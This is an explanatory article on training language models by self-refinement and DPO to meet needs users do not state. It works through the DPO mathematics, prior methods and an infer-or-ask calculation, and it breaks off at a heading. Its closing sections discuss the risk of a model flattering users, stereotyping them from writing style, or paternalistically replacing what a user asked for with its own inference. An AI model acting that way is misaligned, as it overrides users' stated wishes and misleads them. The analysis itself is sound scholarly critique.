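# Training language models on their own refined answers to meet needs users do not state

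## How self-refinement and preference optimisation work

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes one fragment (a token) at a time. Developers usually improve its answers with examples or comparisons made by people, which are expensive to collect. Self-refinement with preference optimisation is meant to avoid most of that labour. The model answers a user, assesses its own answer, rewrites it, and then trains on the contrast between the two versions. Some researchers have used this method to address unstated needs, which are things that would make an answer more useful to the user but that the user has not put into words. The clearest published case is *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to chatbots that talk with people in distress.

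In one sample dialogue, a student tells the chatbot that methods from other people's papers do not work on the student's own model, and that the supervisor has a low opinion of the student. Suppose the chatbot's original answer is that this sounds hard and that it is sorry to hear it. A fixed instruction then tells the same chatbot to assess and improve that answer. In a step called self-reflection, the chatbot first writes down its reading of the user: a junior researcher who has already tried the obvious fixes, is anxious, and may be wondering whether the failures prove a lack of talent. With those notes in its context, it then writes a refined answer, explaining that published methods often fail on a new setup and that this is weak evidence about anyone's ability, and asking what exactly the supervisor said.

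The training program stores the conversation with a preference pair, made up of the refined answer, labelled "chosen", and the original answer, labelled "rejected". Nobody asks the student which answer is better, and the student had not requested anything that the refined answer added. Using pairs from many conversations, the program adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more probable relative to answers like the rejected ones. The pairs leave out the model's notes, so the model has to learn to produce, from the conversation alone, the kind of answer it previously reached only after writing notes. The updated model then generates new pairs and trains on those, and each such cycle is called a round.

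### From examples to comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make a good answer to a given conversation more probable. The model learns by imitation, so it needs a collection of good answers, and the training doesn't show it which answers to avoid.

Ye and colleagues first fine-tune a model this way on support conversations that people annotated, and call the result M0. They found that such models fall back on stock openings such as "It sounds like...", so they move on to preference data. Each record in that data holds a conversation and two answers, one marked as better.

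Developers usually train models on such records with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call RLHF the de facto standard for fitting models to human preferences.

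To turn choices into scores, RLHF needs some assumption about how people choose. The common one is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a conversation $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and says that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

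Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities.

### The reference model and the DPO loss

A language model trained only to maximise a reward model's score will find bad answers that score well. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and penalises the model being trained for moving away from it. The training goal is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those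 it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Earlier work had already shown that this penalised goal has an exact solution that one can write down. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution into a way of training the language model without a separate reward model. The best possible model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

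$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula can also run backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

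and the troublesome last term depends only on the conversation. It is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so the term cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all, only probabilities that the two language models can report directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on that expression. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the shifts in the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, measured from the reference model:

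$$s_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad s_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

DPO then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is the conversation, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing").
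- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks, $\sigma$ is the function defined above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

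The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both shifts and the margin are 0. The loss is then $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 relative to the reference and lowered the rejected answer's by 6. The margin is $0.1 \times (4 - (-6)) = 1.0$. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.731, the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.731$, or 0.313. A rise of 4 makes the chosen answer about 55 times as probable, but an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in a forty-token answer each token becomes only about 10% more probable on average.

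In the same example, $\beta = 0.5$ would give a margin of 1.0 once the two log-probabilities had moved apart by 2, while $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ye and colleagues use, requires a separation of 10. A larger $\beta$ therefore lowers the loss with a smaller change in the log-probabilities, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, chose 0.5 because they wanted a chatbot that would avoid a forbidden topic when instructed to and otherwise behave as before.

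Pairs that the model already orders correctly also lose influence as training goes on. Each pair's effect on the parameters is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once the margin reaches 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests of DPO with the weighting, GPT-4 preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the algorithm that RLHF normally uses.

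The loss leaves one thing open. It sees only the separation of 10, and a chosen answer that fell by 2 beside a rejected answer that fell by 12 would give exactly the same 0.313. As D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out, DPO can raise both answers, lower both, or move them in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues add a second term that bears on this, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer:

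$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \gamma = 1$$

They give instability in DPO training as the reason. The extra term also pushes the chosen answer's own probability upwards, which DPO alone does not guarantee. (Their paper prints the DPO term without its leading minus sign. Minimising it in that form would favour the rejected answers, so this is presumably a slip in typesetting.)

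When training is repeated over several rounds, each round needs a choice of which model to freeze as the reference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper, uses the current model as the new reference at the start of every round. With this choice, $\beta$ limits how far the model moves within a round, but no term in the loss measures how far it has moved since the start of the first round.

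The theory also does not match its use on self-refined answers. Bradley and Terry described noisy choices that somebody makes between two options, but in the emotional-support study nobody chooses between the answers. The refined answer is labelled as preferred because the model wrote it second. DPO processes these labels like any others and treats them as evidence about preferences, whether or not they are.

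### Where the parts came from

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced critique and revision into the training of language models in *Constitutional AI*. The group, at Anthropic, wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They gave a model requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer accordingly. They drew each instruction at random from a list of sixteen written principles, and had the model critique and revise its answer four times for every request.

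Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate the revised answers but, unlike in the later method, did not use the originals as rejected answers. Preference pairs came from a separate stage, where a model compared two new answers and picked the less harmful one. They noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were still generally less harmful. A rewrite can therefore improve an answer even when the stated diagnosis is wrong, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the diagnosis.

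A few months later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same steps to improve answers without any training. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, for up to four iterations. Their dialogue example comes close to the idea of an unstated need. A user mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply "lacks understanding of user's needs and state of mind", and the refined reply briefly describes the sport and asks whether the user has played before.

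With GPT-4 as the model, the refined dialogue answers received 74.6% of preferences and the direct answers 25.4%. In mathematics, the share of problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to feedback that missed the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. Self-Refine changed the answers but not the model, so the whole procedure had to be repeated for every new conversation.

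*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) introduced training a model on its own judgements of its answers. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them on a five-point scale, without rewriting any. The highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the improved model repeated the process. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% before the first DPO round to 15.4% after one and 20.4% after two.

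Within weeks, in February 2024, Castricato and colleagues combined rewriting with DPO. They observed that an answer and its revision already form a preference pair, so one can skip the ranking stage of Constitutional AI and run DPO directly on the two texts. They credit Huang and colleagues with doing much the same at the same time. In August, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published a variant in which a stronger model makes small corrections to a weaker model's answer. They argued that two texts with few differences give a clearer training signal.

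To support pairing a draft with its revision, Ye and colleagues cite a later paper, *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method called SynPO. Four rounds of SynPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected score from 6.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. But SynPO relies on several things that the emotional-support study lacks. Before each round, Dong and colleagues train a separate "response improver" to turn the model's answers into GPT-4 Turbo's answers on 18,000 prompts. A scoring model then keeps only the pairs with a wide gap in quality. The rejected answer always comes from the initial model, so after the first round the pairs no longer consist of a draft and its revision. SynPO's results are therefore weak evidence that a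 model can improve by reading, correcting and rewarding its own answers.

Apart from some substitutions during filtering, one model in the emotional-support study writes the original answer, the reflection and the refined answer, and no second model compares the two answers.

### The argument in five premises

Ye and colleagues argue that repeated training makes a model better at meeting needs users do not state. Their argument can be reconstructed as five premises, all of which the conclusion requires.

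1. The conversation holds evidence of the need. If the student's messages fit a wish for practical advice as well as they fit a wish for reassurance, no amount of reflection will settle which is wanted, and the honest course is to ask. The study treats what users want as a mixture of lasting traits and passing emotional needs, and assumes that both show in the dialogue.

2. A model told to reflect reads that evidence correctly. This is a claim about the model, where the previous premise was about the text. Ye and colleagues rest it on the general ability of language models to draw inferences from context. Their instruction asks for a good deal, including the user's personality, and a model will fill in that field whether or not the conversation supports an entry.

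3. A revision that uses the reading serves the user better than the original answer did. The labels depend on this premise, since the refined answer counts as chosen by default. A rewrite could also be better for reasons unconnected with the reading, such as smoother prose, or it could fit the reading closely and be less use to the person. In the example, the student might have preferred a suggestion about the experiment.

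4. Training transfers that advantage and not its by-products. DPO receives two texts and a label, with no note of why one of them won. If refined answers also tend to be longer or warmer, or to end with a question, the loss rewards those features along with the better understanding. The study's hope is that the trained model will answer as if it had reflected, without writing the reflection.

5. Repetition adds gains faster than errors. Ye and colleagues argue that self-refined pairs keep improving along with the model, while a fixed set of human or GPT-4 answers has less and less left to teach. But the same model supplies the readings, the rewrites and hence the labels in every round. If it mistakes every complaint for a plea for reassurance, training strengthens the habit, and the next round's pairs come from a model that has it more firmly.

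## What an unstated need is

An unstated need is something that would make an answer serve the user better but that the user has not asked for in words. Anyone can check whether the user asked for it by reading the conversation. Testing whether it would help means comparing two answers that differ only in whether they supply it, and seeing which one leaves the user better off. The result depends on who the user is, so the message alone may not be enough to tell.

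Suppose a user writes, "My landlord says I have to be out by the 30th". A tenant who doubts that the landlord can do this needs legal facts, such as how much notice the law requires. A tenant who knows the notice is valid and is losing a home of twelve years needs comfort. A tenant who has accepted the move but has no new flat or van needs practical help. The message contains no request, and the model receives the same words in each case, but the best answer for one tenant is close to useless for another.

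### What it is easy to confuse with a need

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and offering several is still just a sensible reading of the stated request. Someone who asks for help with one bug has a fully unstated need to learn about others, since they presumably want the whole program to work. The model should therefore point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.

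Anthropic also lists "background desiderata", standards that users take for granted and might not mention even if someone asked about their goals. For example, a programmer expects the model not to switch to another programming language, and a tenant expects it not to invent a statute. These standards fit the definition of an unstated need, but practically everyone who sends the same message shares them, so a model can meet them without knowing anything about the particular user. Self-reflection is supposed to help with needs that differ between people who send the same message.

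A lasting preference, such as a liking for short answers, applies across a person's conversations. It affects how a model should meet a need but is little help in identifying the need, since all three tenants might like short answers. All three might also be anxious. An emotional state is evidence about a need, but it can mislead. A model shouldn't assume that an anxious tenant wants comfort, because a legal fact may calm the disputing tenant more than sympathy would.

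The hardest case is a long-term interest that the user might not endorse. Perhaps the disputing tenant would be happier in five years for having left a damp flat without a fight. Whether saying so would serve the tenant depends on whose judgement counts. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and the same test works here. Something counts as an unstated need if the user, after seeing the answers with and without it and having time to think, would prefer the answer that includes it. An interest that fails this test may be real, but it is someone else's view of what is good for the user.

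### Two formal versions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, treat a need as missing information. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the explicit information the user provides and $\mathcal{I}$ for the implicit information that a complete solution depends on, such as unstated assumptions and detailed requirements. A model $f_\theta$ that has only the explicit part produces $\hat{y}$, while the ideal answer $y^*$ draws on both:

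$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(\mathcal{E}), \qquad y^* = f_\theta(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{I})$$

The aim is to reduce the distance between the two answers. Since the model lacks $\mathcal{I}$, it has to estimate it as $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$, by reasoning or by asking, and answer with $f_\theta(\mathcal{E}, \hat{\mathcal{I}})$. In the emotional-support study, the self-reflection notes serve as $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$, and the model produces them by reasoning alone.

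This version suits the disputing tenant, for whom $\mathcal{I}$ would include the country and the date the tenancy began. It suits the grieving tenant less well because it assumes that someone could write down what is missing. The "ideal" answer is also only what the same model would write if it had all the relevant information, so a model that is bad at condolences would still write bad ones.

The other version needs no list of missing facts. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from a common view of alignment in which a model should maximise the user's latent reward $r(x,y)$, a score for answer $y$ to conversation $x$ that nobody observes. It is the same sort of hidden score that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, except that it belongs to a particular user. Adding a subscript $u$ for that user makes the definition precise.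 An answer $y$ leaves a need unmet if supplying the missing thing would turn it into an answer $y'$ with

$$r_u(x, y') > r_u(x, y),$$

even though $x$ contains no request for it. The three tenants share one $x$ and have three different rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to recover the reward from users' follow-up messages, and their proof that this works rests on idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses the response.

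The reward version covers comfort and tact, which are hard to list as facts, but nobody can inspect a latent reward. Anything the user would score highly also counts under this version, including flattery, unless $r_u$ is defined as the user's judgement on reflection. The information version is narrower, but a third party can check it.

### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company now organises it around five values and calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just follow instructions literally.

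Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI also says that users can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear.

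The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, or who might want an opportunity they have not noticed. In a version from a year earlier, since superseded, OpenAI (2025) discussed ambiguous requests mainly as a source of accidents, such as deleting all the files of a user who says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions "as appropriate".

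Anthropic similarly says that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". Both companies say that their models do not always behave as described. Phrases like "genuine ambiguity" also do not specify how unsure a model should be before it asks.

### When to infer and when to ask

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that a question costs $c$ in the user's time and patience. Suppose also that the user's reply settles the matter, so that the next answer is right. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest need. Answering at once is worth $p$ on average, and asking is worth $1 - c$. Answering at once therefore pays only when

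$$p > 1 - c.$$

In an invented example, 50% of people who send only the landlord message need comfort, 30% need legal facts and 20% need practical help. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.1, the threshold for answering without asking is 0.9, so the model should ask. Someone in distress may find questions tiresome, which could raise the penalty to 0.4. The threshold would then drop to 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so the model should still ask. If the tenant had also written "Can he even do that?", the probability of a legal need might be 0.95, and a question would waste the tenant's time at either penalty.

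Some wrong guesses do harm, and a score of 0 understates that. If a wrong answer is worth $-d$, answering at once is worth $p - (1-p)d$, and the condition becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{1+d}.$$

When asking a question subtracts 0.4 from the score, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9.

The penalty also depends on who receives the wrong answer. A disputing tenant who is offered comfort may give up a home they had a right to keep, while giving legal facts to a grieving tenant is merely clumsy. If the first error has a penalty of 2, the second has a penalty of 0.2, and we ignore other errors, comfort has an expected value of $0.5 - 0.3 \times 2 = -0.1$ and legal facts have an expected value of $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. If the model cannot ask, it should therefore give the legal facts, even though comfort is the likelier need. A model that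 reflects and then writes for the most probable reading would wrongly offer comfort.

The calculation assumes that a question always works, which favors asking. If the user's reply leads to the right answer only with probability $q$, asking is worth $q - c$ in the version without penalties, and $q$ is low for people who cannot say what they need. A third option is to write a combined answer with a sentence of sympathy, the main legal check and an offer to help with the move. If that is worth $h$ to each tenant, it beats asking whenever $h > 1 - c$. When $c = 0.4$, a combined answer that is 70% as good as the ideal one is better than asking.

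The model also has to ask useful questions. Huang and colleagues trained a model to do this, using writing tasks based on templates from 266 professionals in 25 fields. The model saw each task's objective and input, but not the recommended procedure or the required form of the output. It could put up to five questions to a second model that had the whole brief and played the user. A question earned a reward of 1 if its answer drew on at least one sentence of the hidden material. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge model checked it against a list of the hidden requirements.

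When the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked the questions, the documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% before training and 51% when GPT-4o asked its own questions. Fine-tuning the models to imitate synthetic conversations lowered the scores to 46% for Qwen and 47% for GPT-4o. The trained model reached only 53% on technology tasks, compared with 83% on social science tasks. The reward teaches a model what to ask, but it has no term for $c$, so it doesn't account for whether a question is worth the user's trouble.

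### How well the first two premises hold

The first premise of the argument for self-refinement is that the conversation holds evidence of the need. The landlord message, sent alone, is a counterexample, because with the shares above even a perfect reader would identify the need correctly only half the time. The premise can be true of only some conversations, and a method that relies on it needs a way to identify them.

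The second premise was that a model reads the evidence correctly. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a simulated town with five characters. The model can see where the characters are and what they are doing, but it must call a tool to look up their moods, plans and availability. For example, a user asks "where is Lin Wei?" but wants to know whether she is free to talk.

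Before it looks anything up, the AURA system writes down the literal question, the implicit needs it considers plausible, and a score from 0 to 1 for the gap between them. A larger gap allows more lookups. Li and colleagues wrote 100 such questions and had a judge model score how well each answer covered the implicit need:

| System | Coverage of implicit needs |
|---|---|
| Literal answer from visible facts, no lookups | 0.223 |
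| Lookups without intent inference | 0.733 |
| Lookups with intent inference (AURA) | 0.804 |

Of the 0.58 improvement over literal answering, 0.51 came with the ability to look things up, and inferring the user's intent added the other 0.07. This matters for self-refinement because a chatbot reflecting on a conversation usually can't look anything up. Li and colleagues found no measurable gain on outside tests where the hidden information was inaccessible or already in the text.

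The average also combines opposite effects. Intent inference raised coverage by 0.29 when the user wanted to know whether someone was available, but lowered it by 0.09 on what Li and colleagues call latent goals, which concern plans nobody has mentioned. In one failure, a user asked whether anyone was planning something for the next day, and one character privately intended to invite another on a hike. AURA correctly scored the gap as large, but used all its lookups on a single character and missed the plan. The system without intent inference found it by going through the list of characters.

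When Li and colleagues then removed AURA's suggestions about which tools to use and kept only the limit on lookups, coverage rose from 0.804 to 0.827. So the useful part of the inference was the rough judgement that the user needed more than the question stated, and the detailed suggestions did slight harm. This is a reason for concern about asking a model to write out a user's profile, emotion and intention before refining an answer.

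The infer-or-ask rule also needs reliable probabilities, which AURA's gap score doesn't provide. Inference helped less when the score was higher (a correlation of −0.33). Li and colleagues describe their rule as a hand-tuned stand-in for value-of-information analysis, the general form of the calculation above. Howard introduced that analysis in 1966, and Rao and Daumé applied it to clarification questions in 2018.

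Even the gain of 0.07 is somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Eight human raters found no clear advantage for AURA over the system without intent inference, and rated AURA's factual accuracy lower. AURA's answers were also nearly twice as long. The needs themselves were somewhat unclear. Two annotators sorted 25 of the questions into five kinds of need and agreed on 17. "Does Zhang Hao look busy?", for example, could be about his availability or his mood.

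### Writing the reading down and checking it

AURA and the model in the emotional-support study both act on their reading of the user without testing it against anything the user has done. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) adds such a test. Its system does a writing task using the preferences it has inferred so far. It compares the result with the user's own text for the same task, revises its description of the preferences to explain the difference, and tries again, up to three times. Then it splits the description into components, such as "use emojis", and a language model scores each component against the user's other texts, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong confirmation). The system drops components whose average score is below 0.25.

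On summaries and emails, PREDICT improved by 41.0% on CIPHER, an earlier method that infers preferences from users' edits in a single step. PREDICT's successor, PROSE, keeps both the repeated revision and the check against several texts. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that PROSE improved on CIPHER by 33% across four models. In both sets of writing experiments, GPT-4o played the user with preferences that the researchers had assigned to it, so there was always a correct and consistent answer to find, which real people may not offer.

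The check guards against wrong readings, but it does less to stop readings that are too generic to be useful. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined an older benchmark, they found that some of its preferences, such as one for "clear" writing, barely affected the text because models write that way anyway. In a support conversation, "This user is anxious and wants to feel heard" has the same weakness, because it is probably true but would fit nearly everyone there.

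PREDICT and PROSE also deal with lasting preferences, which show up in many texts. A dozen old emails may show that a tenant likes short sentences, but they won't show whether the tenant wants a lawyer or sympathy today.

### Stereotyping, privacy and paternalism

When a message contains little evidence of what the user needs, the obvious way to estimate the probabilities is from what people "like this user" tend to want. A model might infer from a tenant's spelling that the tenant is poor or badly educated, and suggest a hostel instead of explaining the law. Anthropic addresses one case of this by telling Claude to avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. A broader rule would have the model use what people say about their situation and ignore what their writing style suggests about their group. This will sometimes lower $p$, and the model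 should then ask more often. Experiments with simulated users cannot show how often models stereotype real users.

Inferring unstated needs raises a privacy concern because people leave things out on purpose. A tenant may not want to discuss the divorce behind a move, and an answer that mentions it is intrusive even if the guess is right. But inferring the need before looking anything up can reduce prying. Li and colleagues wrote 30 questions that public facts could answer and marked certain tools as off limits. A version of AURA that used only the lookups it had inferred to be necessary never used the forbidden tools, while a standard tool-using agent used them in about 26% of runs.

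OpenAI's requirement that users be able to see and correct a model's assumptions conflicts to some extent with privacy, because showing someone a guess about them can embarrass them. A model trained by self-refinement avoids this embarrassment by answering without writing down its assumptions about the user, but this also leaves the user no stated assumption to correct. This would happen, for example, if a grieving tenant received only a page of housing law.

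Paternalism is the most serious of the three objections, because the method assumes that a model can know more about what users need than they have said. Requiring that users would endorse the addition on reflection helps in principle, but the model has to guess what they would endorse. Anthropic's treatment of autonomy suggests a firmer limit. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern and should then try to fix it the user's way. By the same reasoning, an inferred need may add to an answer but should not replace what the person asked for. A tenant who writes that they only want to talk should get a conversation, perhaps with one sentence, which they can ignore, saying that some notices are invalid and that a tenants' advice service can check.

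## How original and refined answers become training pairs

A model's guess about what a user needs affects its training only through the pairs it produces. To build those pairs, Ye and colleagues first fine-tune a general chat model on human support conversations. They then give it conversations written by language models and have it answer and revise its answers.

### Preparing the first model

The human conversations come from ESConv, a collection of 1,295 dialogues between a person seeking help and a supporter. Ye and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the collection and kept the rest for testing. They ran the procedure separately on three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, using a single graphics card. To save memory and preserve what the models had already learned, they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters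 and trains only a small set of added ones.

Fine-tuning on one kind of conversation tends to damage a model's other skills, so the training data also includes 500 general instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. These seem to limit the damage. LLaMA averaged 54.9 on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning, 50.9 after training on ESConv alone, and 53.5 after training on both ESConv and the 500 instructions, which produced the model called M0.

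M0 then practises on conversations from ExTES (11,167 dialogues) and ServeForEmo (3,749), in which language models wrote both sides. Ye and colleagues concede that the supporters' answers may fall short of human quality, but they use the datasets mainly for the variety of the users' messages. Because no real person sent those messages, the needs M0 infers from them can be judged plausible or implausible but never confirmed.

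The training program cuts off a dialogue after one of the user's messages and gives M0 everything up to that point. The supporter's earlier messages come from the dataset, so M0 always takes over from another model.

### One conversation through every field

In this invented example, a man tells the chatbot that he has had a bad week, that his mother fell in March, and that he drives two hours every weekend to look after her. Then he writes, "My sister says she's too busy to help. I missed my daughter's recital again on Saturday." M0 receives the dialogue and a short description of its task, and generates its original answer: "I'm sorry to hear that. It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed. It's important to take care of yourself too."

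The same model now receives a longer prompt, together with the conversation and that answer. The prompt describes eight support strategies, such as asking questions, reflecting feelings and making suggestions. It tells the model to understand the user, rate the answer from 1 to 5, name its weaknesses and rewrite it. The model has to return all of this as one block of JSON, a text format with named fields:

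| Field | Invented content |
|---|---|
| User profile | Father in his forties who looks after his mother alone at weekends |
| User emotion | Tired, guilty about his daughter, resentful of his sister |
| User personality | ISFJ, dutiful, avoids conflict |
| User intention | Wants his sister to share the work |
| Evaluation score | 2 |
| Feedback | Generic. Ignores the recital and the sister. Should suggest one concrete step. |
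| Refined response | "Missing the recital again must hurt, especially when you're the only one making that drive. Could you ask your sister for one fixed weekend a month, rather than for help in general?" |

The man never asked how to approach his sister, so the suggestion is a guess, possibly a good one, at an unstated need. Nothing he wrote supports the age and personality type attributed to him. The prompt encourages such entries by listing the Myers-Briggs types (four-letter labels from a popular personality test) as an example of what to put under personality.

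The equations that Ye and colleagues give for this step differ from the prompt they print. Write $M_t$ for the current model, $I$ for the instructions, $C$ for the conversation, $y$ for the original answer and $\tilde{y}$ for the refined one. The model first infers a profile $u$ and an emotional state $s$, and then refines:

$$(u, s) = M_t(I, C), \qquad \tilde{y} = M_t(I, C, u, s, y)$$

In the equations, the reading depends only on the conversation, but the prompt also gives the model the original answer before it writes its reading, so the answer can influence the reading. Having just seen "feeling overwhelmed" in the answer, M0 could easily enter "overwhelmed" as the man's emotion, although he sounds at least as guilty as overwhelmed.

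The order of the fields also matters, because a language model writes from left to right. M0 writes the score before it lists any weaknesses, so the score cannot draw on that list. The prompt also asks for weaknesses and a rewrite whatever the score is, so M0 has to criticize its original answer even if it gives that answer a 5.

Of all these fields, the program keeps only the refined answer for the pair.

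### The filters and the substituted answers

Ye and colleagues first clean the dialogues by merging consecutive messages from the same speaker and treating whoever speaks first as the person seeking help. They also drop the first turn and the last two, assuming that these are mostly greetings, so the man's hello produces no pair. If a turn means one exchange, the average dialogue lengths imply that each dialogue has about five points left where a pair could be made, or roughly 78,000 across the two datasets. Ye and colleagues do not seem to say how many pairs they trained on.

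Two further filters replace the refined answer with another text. Small models often produce broken JSON, so the program lets the model try again up to three times. If the output still cannot be read, the program uses the "golden" answer, meaning the supporter's reply at that point in the original dataset. It makes the same substitution when the refined answer is more than twice as long as the original one. (The description also mentions the golden answer's length as a yardstick, without explaining when it applies.)

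M0's original answer to the man has 19 words, so if the program counts words, the limit is 38. The refined answer has 32, so it passes. If M0 had added "And could your daughter play the piece for you this week?", the total would have been 43, and the program would have thrown away the whole rewrite, including the part about the sister.

GPT-4 wrote the "golden" answers in the synthetic datasets, according to Ye and colleagues' appendix. Some of the chosen answers therefore come from a much stronger outside model that had no access to M0's notes or original answer. Pairs with these answers train M0 to imitate GPT-4 and don't involve self-reflection.

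Ye and colleagues do not seem to report how often these substitutions happened, and it is hard to guess. In their prompt, they ask for a refined response that is "short!!!", which suggests that long rewrites were a recurring problem. Supporters in ESConv average 22 words per message, and a model trained on them will often write answers so short that even a modest rewrite exceeds the limit. The substitutions probably cluster where M0's answers were terse or where it had trouble with the format.

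The replacements may not keep the answers short. Supporters in ExTES average 37 words per message. If M0's original answer has 15 words, a golden answer of average length exceeds the limit of 30, and none of the listed filters checks for this.

Ye and colleagues also compare self-refined pairs with pairs in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen answer. If they used the usual filters in this comparison too, the self-refined set contained some GPT-4 answers, so the results understate the difference between the two sources.

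None of the listed filters uses the score from 1 to 5, so an original answer that M0 rated 5 still becomes a rejected answer. Dropping those pairs would require no further scoring, since M0 has already written the score. But M0 scores only the original answer, so the score cannot show that the rewrite was better.

### What the training objective rewards

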